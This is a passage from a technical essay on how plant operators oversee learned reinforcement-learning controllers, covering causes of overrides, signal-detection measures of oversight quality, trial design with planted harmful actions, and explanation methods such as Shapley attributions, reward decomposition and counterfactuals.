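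Unstated constraints, like those in the chiller trials, have the same effect. A manager who overrides the controller to enforce such a constraint is supplying information that the controller lacks, rather than acting out of confusion about the controller's reasons.

An explanation can still help operators decide when to override the controller. If the display attributes a low setpoint to a reading from a sensor that the operator knows is broken, the operator has a good reason to intervene. The explanation then improves oversight even though it makes the operator less likely to accept the controller's proposal. The controller may keep proposing the same action until someone corrects the input or adds the missing constraint.

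The published trials don't show how many overrides have this cause. An interface could easily collect the evidence by prompting operators to record any information they had that the controller lacked.

### Objectives that differ from the operator's

Engineers have to combine everything they want from a plant into a single reward. In Darmstadt, they combined the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for low temperatures, switching machines on, and other things. A cold supply pipe or an extra start has no market price, so the engineers had to choose how much each should count, using the rule-based program as a reference for realistic weights. Someone who has to keep the machines working for ten years might choose different weights.

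In Lademann and colleagues' simulations, the learned controller cut operating costs but ran the combined heat and power units in much shorter stretches than the rule-based program did. For the same total running time, that means about three and a half times as many starts, which wear the equipment out sooner. The average run still exceeded the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, but an operator who valued long runs could reasonably have objected. On the real network, the difference in run length nearly disappeared.

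In the later MAHALO project, Westin, Borst and colleagues found that air traffic controllers responded more favourably to advice when the system's target distance between aircraft was closer to the margin they preferred (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*).

An explanation that lists the reward weights would reveal the disagreement but might sharpen it. An operator who had assumed that an odd start was a glitch would now know that the controller is designed to accept extra starts in exchange for other benefits. Resolving the disagreement requires deciding whose priorities should govern the plant and changing the reward if necessary. Until then, it can be hard to say whether an override was needless, since the operator and the engineers judge the result by different criteria.

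### Accountability

Operators may override a controller they believe is good because they will be held responsible if it fails. Suppose a learned controller saves $200 a day but adds a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of an incident that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $50 a day, so the plant gains an average of $150 a day by leaving the controller on. An operator who receives none of the savings but would be blamed for an incident is better off with the familiar rules, and may switch the controller off even after seeing these numbers.

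A single failure can cost enough to make this motive plausible. Shahab and colleagues cite an average cost of $25,000 to $55,000 per departure from normal conditions in drug manufacturing, and more than $1 million in some cases where product is lost. Uptime Institute's 2025 survey found that one in ten data-centre outages causes serious or severe disruption. Uptime Institute's *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (2025) describes the data-centre industry as risk-averse.

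Responsibility may also help explain why people treat human advice differently from a machine's. Westin's review suggests that someone who follows a colleague's recommendation can share responsibility for the outcome, which isn't possible with a machine. Neubauer and colleagues list liability among the barriers to advanced building control. Neither source measures how often accountability leads to overrides. Measuring that would require an experiment that changes who answers for the outcome while keeping the controller and the display the same.

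An explanation might convince the operator that the risk is smaller than it seemed, and a stored record of the controller's reasons could help the operator defend leaving it on. But a detailed explanation could also make that decision harder to defend, because after an incident, an operator who had seen it would find it harder to claim that nobody could have spotted the problem. To change the incentive itself, management would have to decide who answers for an accepted action, and count lost savings as well as incidents when judging operators' work.

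### Workload, nuisance alarms and earlier automation

Supervising a controller takes effort, and a busy operator may switch it off just to have one less thing to watch. Shahab and colleagues warn that the volume and complexity of information can overwhelm operators, especially if designers haven't considered how people will work with the system. Operators who rarely intervene may also struggle to tell whether a malfunction or a cyberattack caused a fault when they have the least time to investigate.

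A heavy workload can also make people more likely to accept advice. In the MUFASA experiment, participants accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Several said afterwards that when they were busy they had become reactive and cut short their assessment of the conflict, and Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from fully evaluating the advice. A high acceptance rate in heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence of well-founded trust.

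The effect of workload in a plant may also depend on whether the controller runs in advisory mode or under direct control. MUFASA included an equivalent of each. Some suggestions lapsed after 15 seconds unless the participant accepted them, and others took effect unless the participant refused. The researchers found no difference, but participants rarely let the time run out. The distinction would matter a great deal if an operator were away from the screen for an hour.

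False alarms add to operators' workload and can lead them to ignore or disable a system. Apak includes this effect in a table comparing manual, AI-supported and explainable systems, but the table is conceptual and doesn't measure how often operators disable a system. The study of conflict warnings that Westin cites suggests that operators can tolerate many false alarms if they can check them quickly.

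People's attitudes to a new system also depend partly on their experience with earlier automation. If the trade figures on failed process controllers are roughly right, many plant operators have already worked with an advanced controller that somebody eventually switched off. Explaining the new controller's current action doesn't erase that experience, and Westin and colleagues caution that greater transparency can add to the information people have to process.

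### Lack of information, disagreement and incentives

We can sort these causes by asking what the operator would do if they knew every relevant fact, including everything the engineers know about the controller. If they would let the action stand, the override came from a lack of information. If they would still prefer another action for the good of the plant, they disagree with the controller's action. If they agree that the action is good for the plant but would override it anyway to avoid blame or extra work, they are responding to incentives.

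| Cause | Main type | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Lack of information | Help separate sound actions from faults, if the two produce different explanations |
| Unfamiliar strategy | Lack of information or real disagreement | Show the expected benefit, but not change a considered preference |
| Seen errors | Lack of information, if the operator overestimates how often errors will recur | Show which conditions lead to errors |
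| Knowledge the controller lacks | Real disagreement, often justified | Reveal the missing or faulty input |
| Different objectives | Real disagreement | Reveal the priorities in the reward |
| Accountability | Incentives | Provide a record that supports or undermines the operator's defence |
| Workload and nuisance alarms | Incentives | Shorten checks if it is brief, or add to the work |

An override can have several causes at once. An operator might notice an unfamiliar setpoint, remember last month's failure and switch to rule-based control because a shift change is ten minutes away. If the operator then complained that "nobody knows what it's doing," the complaint would be true but would leave out the earlier failure and the shift change. If the designers responded by explaining the setpoint, the operator might find the explanation helpful and still switch the controller off before the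 next shift change.

The rejected replays in MUFASA are harder to classify. A participant who chose a solution in the first week and refused it in the fourth may have had more than one acceptable way to separate two aircraft. Such a rejection can happen without missing information, a lasting disagreement or a bad incentive, and it may do no harm if the replacement works equally well.

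## How can better oversight be told apart from greater confidence?

If operators override a controller less often after engineers add explanations to its display, they may have become better at recognising sound actions, or just more willing to let any action through. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study human oversight of AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence.

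### Overriding as detection

For a learned controller, the signal is a harmful action and the response is an override, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Operator overrides | Operator lets the action stand |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Missed override |
| Sound action | Needless override (false alarm) | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions the operator overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions they override.

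The theory assumes that each action gives the operator an impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. The impressions from sound actions vary along a bell curve. Those from harmful actions vary along a second curve of the same width, centred higher up the scale. The operator overrides whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

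d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.1) = −1.28. When d′ is zero, the operator overrides sound actions as often as harmful ones. The criterion shows where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the operator is reluctant to override, and a negative c means that the operator does so readily.

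A high hit rate is weak evidence of good oversight if the false-alarm rate is nearly as high. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on people who received AI advice, for example on diagnosing skin lesions. When people disagreed with wrong advice, they rejected it 80% of the time, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice they disagreed with. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4.

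### Three displays compared

Suppose a controller takes 1,000 actions, 50 harmful and 950 sound, and operators supervise the same actions with three different displays. The numbers are invented.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions overridden (of 50) | 40 | 27 | 40 |
| Sound actions overridden (of 950) | 285 | 95 | 95 |
| Missed overrides | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 54% | 80% |
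| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.37 | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Criterion c | −0.16 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| All actions accepted | 67.5% | 87.8% | 86.5% |

Replacing display A with display B cuts needless overrides by two-thirds. But d′ hardly changes, so operators are no better at distinguishing harmful actions from sound ones. They are only more willing to accept both, so missed overrides rise from 10 to 23. A manager could have got much the same result by keeping display A and telling operators to intervene less.

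Display C reduces needless overrides just as much, but operators using it don't let through a larger number of harmful actions. Their d′ is about 2.1, so they do distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones better.

Other common measures would make B look like an improvement over A. The share of overrides that stop a harmful action rises from 12% under A to 22% under B, even though operators' sensitivity is the same. The share of correct decisions rises from 70.5% under A to 88.2% under B and 89.5% under C. But an operator who accepted every action would score 95%, because harmful actions are rare.

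### The cost of a missed override

B may still be a better choice than A. Switching from A to B avoids 190 needless overrides and adds 13 missed ones, so B is better if a missed override does less harm than 190/13, or about 14.6, needless ones. C is better than both however much harm each kind of error does, because it has no more errors of either kind than A or B and fewer of one kind.

The same arithmetic shows when supervising individual actions is worthwhile. An operator who accepts everything makes 50 missed overrides and no needless ones. Compared with that, B prevents 27 missed overrides but adds 95 needless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed override does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a needless one. For C the figure is about 2.4. If the controller's worst mistakes only waste a little energy, accepting all its actions may be best for the plant.

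*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* analyses people who work with automatic classifiers, and its model sets the best threshold by the payoffs of the possible outcomes (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019)). In the example here, costs are lowest when

e^(c·d′) = (950 / 50) × (cost of a needless override / cost of a missed one)

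The left side is how many times more likely a harmful action is than a sound one to produce an impression exactly at the threshold. The first factor on the right reflects how rare harmful actions are. We can then solve for how bad a missed override would have to be, relative to a needless one, for each group's threshold to be right. Operators with display A act as if a missed override were about 24 times as bad as a needless one, and those with display B as if it were about eight times as bad.

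At a given plant, how much more a missed override costs than a needless one depends on the kind of harm. A needless override of a chiller setpoint might waste a few dollars of electricity, while a missed override that spoils a batch of medicine could cost tens of thousands. At that ratio, A would be far better than B. Using one cost ratio for all harmful actions would hide this, so trials should report costly and trivial harms separately.

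The right threshold can also vary between actions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calculates that people should be more willing to report a problem when an automatic system issues an alert, and less willing when it doesn't. If its warnings were informative, a display that flagged doubtful actions could therefore raise operators' overall d′ by making them stricter with the flagged actions and more lenient with the rest.

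### Acceptance rates, trust scales and satisfaction ratings

B and C have similar acceptance rates, 87.8% and 86.5%. A manager who chose the one with the higher rate would pick B, which lets through more than twice as many harmful actions.

Trust questionnaires have a similar problem. They usually produce one score for the whole system, and operators can base their answers only on what they noticed. Operators using B let 13 more harmful actions through than those using C, but if the damage is a slightly higher energy bill, or wear that appears next year, nothing during the shift would lower their trust. Both groups also interrupt the plant equally rarely over sound actions, so B could easily get the same trust score as C.

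Satisfaction ratings are even less useful for judging whether oversight has improved. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) used a standard scale that includes items on whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and seemingly complete. An operator could truthfully agree with all of these after reading a clear, complete and convincing explanation of a harmful action.

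Newen and colleagues also tested trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves. They thought this match could not be verified directly in practice, so they asked whether people gave higher trust ratings to the better of two image classifiers. This is more informative than a single trust score because the ratings can be checked against which classifier is better. But a plant operator usually has to find one controller's bad actions rather than choose between two controllers, and someone might rank two controllers correctly without being able to find those actions.

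Ratings become much more useful when operators give them for individual actions. Suppose operators rate their trust in each action before seeing its effects, and researchers know which actions are harmful. If operators rate harmful actions clearly lower than sound ones, the display is helping them tell the two apart. Researchers can also calculate the hit and false-alarm rates for each possible cut-off on the rating scale. Plotting these pairs of rates shows whether two displays differ in sensitivity or only in threshold, without assuming that the two bell curves have equal widths.

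Overall trust scores are still useful because an operator who distrusts a controller may switch it off before any individual action comes up for review, and a questionnaire can help explain why. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) also defends asking people about their confidence and understanding, partly because their answers may help predict whether they will adopt a system. It adds that researchers should check whether those beliefs match how well the explanation works.

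### Planting harmful actions

To calculate a hit rate, researchers need harmful actions, and a controller good enough to install produces few of them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the controller acts every five minutes, collecting 50 harmful actions would take about 174 days, and some might still go unrecognised. A trial therefore has to plant harmful actions, and enough of them to reveal a difference between displays. With ten per display, operators would catch about eight with display C and five with display B, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 50 per display, they would catch 40 and 27, a gap much harder to attribute to chance.

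Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a test of this general kind, in which people would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode bad decisions. The alternative is a checklist of items such as operator training and a stop button. Checklists are cheaper, but an installation can pass one even if its operators never catch a fault. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests need a lot of time and expertise, and that results from one setting may not transfer to another.

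Researchers should not send planted harmful actions to working equipment. They can use a simulator, or run the controller in advisory mode and have software block any planted action that the operator accepts. In a simulator, operators know that nothing will break, which could make them less careful. In either setup, operators may look harder than usual if faults appear every few minutes. Keeping the share of planted actions the same for every display makes the comparison fair, but operators will probably still catch a larger share of harmful actions than they would in everyday work.

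The comparison should also include a display with no explanation, as Gyevnar and Towers recommend. Without it, researchers can't tell whether operators caught the faults because of the explanation or because the faults were obvious from the sensor readings.

A small test needs an adjustment when an operator catches every planted action, because the hit rate is then 1 and z(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of how well people tell hazardous scenes from safe ones, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n. An operator who catches ten out of ten planted actions then has a hit rate of 0.95.

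Sensitivity can be low even when a display contains the necessary information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists other reasons why people may miss relevant cues, including poor presentation, too little time, and lapses in attention or training. If an operator using display A looks away for half of the actions, the hit rate falls to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 15%, which reduces d′ from 1.37 to 0.78 although the display is the same. Trials should therefore record whether operators looked at the display before each action took effect. An override that comes too late to prevent the damage should count as a miss.

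### Deciding which actions are harmful

An action is harmful only in comparison with what would have replaced it. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the plant is in state s, action a goes ahead, and the controller then continues as usual. If the operator would have replaced a with b, then a was harmful when

Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) > m

where m is a margin that excludes differences too small to matter. The reward in this formula has to reflect what the plant's owner wants, which may differ from the reward used in training. If the override would have switched the controller off for the rest of the shift, the calculation for b has to assume that the fallback controller runs the plant afterwards.

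The plant carries out either the controller's action or the operator's, so its records can't show the results of both. The effects may also take hours to appear. A controller that empties a heat-storage tank at 2 p.m. may save money immediately but leave the building short of heat at 6 p.m. By then it has taken dozens of other actions, any of which could have contributed to the shortage.

Even an observed outcome can mislead. If the controller emptied the tank because the forecast was mild, and an unexpected cold front then arrived, the action turned out badly but may have been sensible at the time. An operator who let it stand made no mistake. Labels should therefore depend on the results someone could have expected at the time, given what the controller knew and anything else the operator knew.

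Researchers could estimate the missing result with a model, but not the controller's own. A controller normally picks the action that its own estimates rank highest, so almost none of its actions would be harmful by those estimates. An independent simulator is better but can still mislead, as the one for the Darmstadt heating network did.

Experts could label the actions instead, but they may mistake an unfamiliar strategy for a harmful one. An operator who overrode a sound but unusual action would then get credit for a hit. Experts may also contradict themselves, as the air traffic controllers in MUFASA did when they rejected some of their own earlier solutions.

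Small labelling errors greatly distort the hit rate and d′ when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the judges of display C wrongly label 5% of the 950 sound actions as harmful, regardless of whether operators overrode them. This adds about 48 actions to the 50 that really are harmful. Operators overrode only about five of the added actions, so the apparent hit rate falls from 80% to 46%, and d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.2. Display C, the best display, would then seem less sensitive than A and B really are.

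Planting avoids much of this uncertainty, because researchers can choose actions whose harm is clear. For example, they might give the controller a temperature reading 5 °C too low and keep the resulting actions that would breach a safety limit. But if they plant only blatant faults, they won't learn whether operators can catch subtle ones. A useful set would include faults of varying difficulty. It would also include sound actions that look odd, because otherwise an operator could score well by overriding anything unfamiliar.

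### How researchers evaluate explainable reinforcement learning

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) develops explanations for learned controllers and similar systems. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure explainability. Many researchers don't test their explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included user studies.

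Researchers use "objective" in two senses. In *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests, objective evaluation means measuring an explanation without human judges, mainly for fidelity (how accurately it reflects the system) and stability. *XRL-Bench* is rightly cautious about human ratings, because people favour simple explanations and may reward persuasiveness. Gyevnar and Towers instead use "objective" for measurements of what people do with an explanation, and only this second kind of test can show whether oversight has improved.

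Fidelity still matters, because an operator can't judge a controller from a false account of it, but a high fidelity score can be misleading. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simple models to imitate learned policies so that people could read the simple models instead. In a lunar-landing game, one decision tree chose the same action as the original policy in 78% of states but achieved only 46% of its game score. Another simple model matched the policy's action in 73% of states and scored almost twice as much as the policy. The states in which a model and the policy differ can evidently matter a lot. If they include the harmful actions, the simple model will give the operator a wrong explanation of the behavior they most need to understand.

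Qian and colleagues had fifty participants use a decision tree to predict what it would do in four situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then rate their overall trust in it from 1 to 5. The paper calls the trust test a "Trust Calibration Task" and also describes it as rating agents shown in paired game clips. Under either description, the measure is a five-point trust rating. The paper describes no planted bad actions, and a higher rating shows better calibration only if the tree deserves more trust. The prediction task tested whether participants could follow the tree's branches, not whether they could judge its choices. The branches referred to numbered features with no plain meaning, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

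Advice on deploying these systems also tends to leave out error detection. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) name building user trust as the focus of explanations once a system is in use. They suggest communicating the system's intentions and uncertainty and letting people correct its errors, which could well help operators. But for this phase they recommend measuring fidelity, relevancy, cognitive load and performance, none of which directly counts the harmful actions that people catch.

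Gyevnar and Towers argue that good ratings alone don't show that an explanation works. They want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. Their suggested tests include asking people to predict a system's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. For people who work alongside a system, they suggest measuring how well the team completes its task.

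These tests are better than a satisfaction survey, but they still don't measure oversight. Display B changed operators' behaviour considerably without making them better at detecting harm. An operator might also predict that a controller will start a third chiller without knowing that this would overload the power supply. The team's score comes closer, because it would fall if operators let expensive mistakes through. However, it mixes sensitivity with willingness to override, and in a trial without harmful actions, operators would score well by accepting everything.

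Towers and colleagues carried out one of the proposed tests. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man players, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw explanations of the players' decisions and had to pick the right goal from the four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
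|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past behaviour | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the description of the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. With the description, those who felt very confident were right only 20.8% of the time. Ranking the explanations by self-rated understanding would put the description second, ahead of the reward forecast, even though the forecast produced more correct answers than the description. Participants had only four questions per explanation, and some said they found the task or the explanations confusing, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the mismatch between ratings and results.

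The player trained to lose a life is the closest this study comes to a harmful controller. Even with the video, the most successful explanation overall, participants identified that goal in only 45 of 100 answers and mistook it for trying to survive in 21. They also chose from four options that included the harmful goal, a hint that a plant operator wouldn't get.

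## How can the behaviour of a learned controller be explained?

An operator who asks why a learned controller chose a setpoint can mean several things. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish a controller's behaviour (why it chose this action), its outcomes (what makes the results good or bad) and its predictions (why it estimates that the results will be good). The explanations can differ. For example, if a controller uses the outdoor temperature to choose between two equally efficient pumps, that reading has a large effect on its behaviour, but the energy bill would be the same without it. Beechey and colleagues show that earlier studies often confused these questions, which made some of their explanations misleading.

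Researchers call an explanation of one action local and an explanation of general behaviour global. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) also separates methods that analyse a controller after training from methods that engineers build into it beforehand.

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A chiller plant's rule sequence would hold the condenser water, which returns from the cooling towers to the chillers, at 24 °C. The learned controller orders 21 °C instead, as the one in the trials by Luo and colleagues often did. Its model predicts that over the next hour the tower fans will use 20 kW more and the chillers 50 kW less, a net saving of 30 kW. The order depends on readings of the cooling load and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that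 evaporation can reach and therefore limits how cold the towers can make the water. The wet-bulb sensor reads 15 °C.

### Attributing an action to sensor readings

Feature attribution measures how much each of the controller's inputs contributed to an action. The simplest method, perturbation, is to change one reading, keep the others fixed and see how far the setpoint moves. If raising the wet-bulb reading from 15 to 17 °C moves the setpoint from 21 to 22.5 °C, while a modest change in the load barely moves it, the wet-bulb reading matters more.

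Gradient methods do the same for very small changes. For a policy π and a reading sⱼ, they calculate

gⱼ(s) = |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|

which is 0.75 for the wet-bulb reading, because the setpoint rises by 0.75 °C for each degree. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current state. If the controller had already reached the lowest setpoint its limits allow, small changes in any reading would leave it there. Every gradient would be zero, and the operator might conclude that none of the readings mattered. Gradients for a temperature and a load also have different units, so engineers have to put the readings on a common scale before ranking them.

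When inputs can substitute for each other, changing one at a time can miss their influence. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-member parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a bill. If all three vote for it, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so someone testing the parties one at a time would conclude that none had any influence.

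Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the parties could join. The second party to join always creates the majority, and each party is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. For a controller, the readings take the place of the parties. The credit for reading i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

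where n is the number of readings, the sum covers every set C of readings that leaves out i, and v(C) is the average setpoint to expect if only the readings in C are known.

Suppose the controller's average setpoint is 24 °C. Knowing only the wet-bulb reading lowers the expected setpoint to 22 °C, knowing only the load lowers it to 23.5 °C, and knowing both gives the actual 21 °C. Then

φ(wet-bulb) = ½(22 − 24) + ½(21 − 23.5) = −2.25 °C

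φ(load) = ½(23.5 − 24) + ½(21 − 22) = −0.75 °C

The two shares add up to the full 3 °C drop, and the operator can see from them that the dry air accounts for most of it. The operator can't see why dry air should lead to colder water, or whether colder water saves energy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that Shapley values applied to a policy show what makes an action likely, not what makes the controller perform well.

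The shares also explain a departure from the controller's own average, which happens to equal the rule sequence's setpoint here. If the controller averaged 22 °C, the shares would explain a drop of 1 °C, but the operator wanted to know about a drop of 3 °C. A controller that never varies never departs from its average, so the shares have nothing to explain. When Qian and colleagues analysed a game-playing policy that always chose the same action, the attributions were close to zero. An operator whose controller was stuck on one setpoint would likewise get an almost blank explanation.

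Calculating v(C) requires a way to fill in the unknown readings. Filling them in at random can produce impossible combinations, such as a chiller that is off but drawing 200 kW, and Qian and colleagues warn that attributions based on such combinations are unreliable. Like Beechey and colleagues, they average over states that the controller visits and that match the known readings.

An explanation that credits inputs for helping to predict a controller's output can give credit to an input that the controller doesn't use. Suppose a plant has two wet-bulb sensors and the controller uses only one. Because the two normally agree, the unused sensor's reading also helps to predict the setpoint, so it gets some of the credit. An operator who knew that this sensor was broken might then override an action that didn't depend on it.

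Exact Shapley values soon require too much computation as the number of readings grows, because n readings form 2ⁿ sets. For the 50 sensor values used by Luo and colleagues' controller, that is about 10¹⁵ sets per explanation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to estimate the attributions for any state directly. They can keep updating it as the policy changes, which would suit a controller that engineers retrain every day.

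The attributions then come from a second neural network, which can make its own errors. Beechey and Şimşek prove that a flexible enough network gives exact attributions if training finds the best possible solution, but real training may fall short. They also adjust the estimated attributions to add up to the right total, by spreading any discrepancy equally across the readings. An operator could therefore see attributions that add up correctly even though some are wrong.

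### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition shows what the controller stands to gain from an action. Before training, engineers divide the reward into named parts, and the controller learns a separate estimate for each:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qₖ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is again the expected total reward, and Qₖ is the share that comes from part k. The controller selects the action with the highest sum. To compare actions a and b, a program calculates the difference for each part:

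Δₖ(s, a, b) = Qₖ(s, a) − Qₖ(s, b)

In the condenser-water example, the reward is the negative of the energy used. Over one hour, the estimates in kWh might be:

| Part of the reward | Order 21 °C | Keep 24 °C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower fans | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| Chillers | −350 | −400 | +50 |
| Total | −410 | −440 | +30 |

An operator who had noticed only the extra fan power would see what the plant should gain from it. Because the controller chooses by the total, the table contains the numbers that determined the action. Septon and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that analyse the controller only after training.

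The separate estimates account for how often each reward or penalty occurs, which the reward function alone doesn't show. In the version of Pac-Man that Septon and colleagues used, normal pills earned the fewest points, but an agent trained without special weights concentrated on them because the maze contained so many. In a plant, a small penalty for starting a pump could likewise dominate the controller's behaviour if pumps start often.

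A full comparison is harder to read when the reward has many parts, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action has advantages of 50, 6 and 4 and disadvantages of 20 and 5, the 50 is enough, since the disadvantages total 25. The method also identifies the main disadvantage, the 20. The explanation leaves out the disadvantage of 5, even if it represents wear on a machine that the operator is trying to protect.

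*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022) tested the method on a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. The reward had three parts, for following a target pitch angle, keeping passengers comfortable and staying above a minimum altitude. At one point the controller was lowering the nose more slowly than the target required. Charts of the separate estimates for each command were too similar to explain the choice, but the differences between commands explained it. Lowering the nose faster would have followed the target more closely, but passengers were already at the comfort limit of 0.7 times normal gravity.

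Lemos also counted how often each part of the reward was decisive over a stretch of flight. A similar count for a chiller plant could show an operator that chiller power was the decisive part of the reward for eleven of the last twelve actions.

A practical limitation of the method is that the controller must compare estimates for a fixed list of actions, so Lemos allowed only three elevator adjustments at each step: 0.1° up, 0.1° down or none. Training also took considerably longer than without decomposition. Lemos didn't test the explanations on pilots. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand how objectives influence a policy, but adds that people need further explanation before they can act on them. In the chiller plant, for example, the operator would still have to find out whether the 50 kWh saving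 was realistic.

### Comparing an action with the usual one

People ask "why?" and "why not?" more than other questions about a system, according to research cited in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An operator used to 24 °C will probably want to know why the controller didn't choose it. A contrastive explanation compares the action the controller chose with the one the operator expected, as the reward differences do.

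A counterfactual explanation compares two situations instead. It tells the operator what would have had to be different for the controller to choose the usual action. A program can search for the smallest such change:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = b

where s is the current state, s′ is an altered state, b is the usual action and d measures the size of the change. In the example, the program could leave the load alone and raise the wet-bulb reading until the setpoint returned to 24 °C. At 0.75 °C of setpoint per degree, that happens at 19 °C. The operator learns that the controller would have kept the usual setpoint if the wet-bulb reading had been 19 °C.

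There may be many such changes. For example, a lower load might also have brought the setpoint back to 24 °C. Whether that counts as a smaller change than a 4 °C difference in wet-bulb temperature depends on how the engineers scaled d. The program might also suggest a state that the plant could never reach. Retzlaff and colleagues say that counterfactuals show directly how inputs affect outputs, but warn that each one covers little of a complex model's behaviour, so people need several queries to understand the whole.

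Neither comparison explains how colder water reduces the plant's power use. *Distal Explanations* argues that rewards usually don't form a complete explanation because they aren't linked to the variables that produce them. Its method uses a causal model to link an action to those variables and then to the reward. For the chiller plant, the model would show that colder condenser water lowers the pressure the chillers' compressors work against, so they use less power. The method includes only enough causes to answer the question, to avoid overwhelming the person who asked. If engineers draw the causal links incorrectly, the method will give a clear but incorrect explanation.

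### Predicting the consequences

A display can also show the results the controller's model predicts, such as the water temperature and power use over the next hour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most work on expected outcomes predicted future states (16 works), and the next largest group predicted future rewards (10).

The predictions can come with a measure of uncertainty. Luo and colleagues' controller already calculates one, the spread σ of its ten networks' predictions around their average μ. If the predicted saving in the condenser-water example had an average of 30 kW and a spread of 5 kW, a display could show

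μ ± 2σ = 20 to 40 kW

The operator can compare this range with the plant's meters afterwards, which isn't possible with an attribution.

The spread measures only how much the networks disagree, and ten networks trained on the same records can all give the same wrong answer. Some controllers don't make such predictions, because their policy network turns readings directly into setpoints. Engineers can add a separate model of the plant, but its forecast describes the expected effect of an action, not why the controller chose it.

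### Finding a faulty sensor

Now suppose the wet-bulb sensor is stuck at 15 °C on a humid afternoon when the true wet-bulb temperature is 21 °C. Cooling towers can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, and in practice the water stays a few degrees above it, so the towers can't reach the 21 °C setpoint. The fans run at full speed and waste electricity while the water stays at about 25 °C.

If a fault leaves the controller with the same readings as on a dry day, it gives the same order. Any explanation that a program calculates from those readings will also be the same, so the explanation alone can't reveal the fault. To find it, the operator has to compare the explanation with information the controller doesn't receive.

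| Explanation | What the operator sees on both days | How it could reveal the stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Wet-bulb reading −2.25 °C, load −0.75 °C | Shows which reading to check |
| Reward decomposition | Fans −20 kWh, chillers +50 kWh | Doesn't mention a sensor |
| Counterfactual | With a wet-bulb reading of 19 °C, the setpoint would be 24 °C | Gives a condition to compare with the weather |
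| Predicted consequences | Saving of 20 to 40 kW, water at 21 °C | Fails to match the meters afterwards |

The counterfactual would probably help the most. An operator who has just walked in from muggy air, or who can see a weather report, can tell that the real wet-bulb temperature is above 19 °C and that the order is based on a false reading. The threshold also shows how large an error has to be before it matters. But this only works if the program happens to vary the wet-bulb reading, since a counterfactual about the load would not reveal the error.

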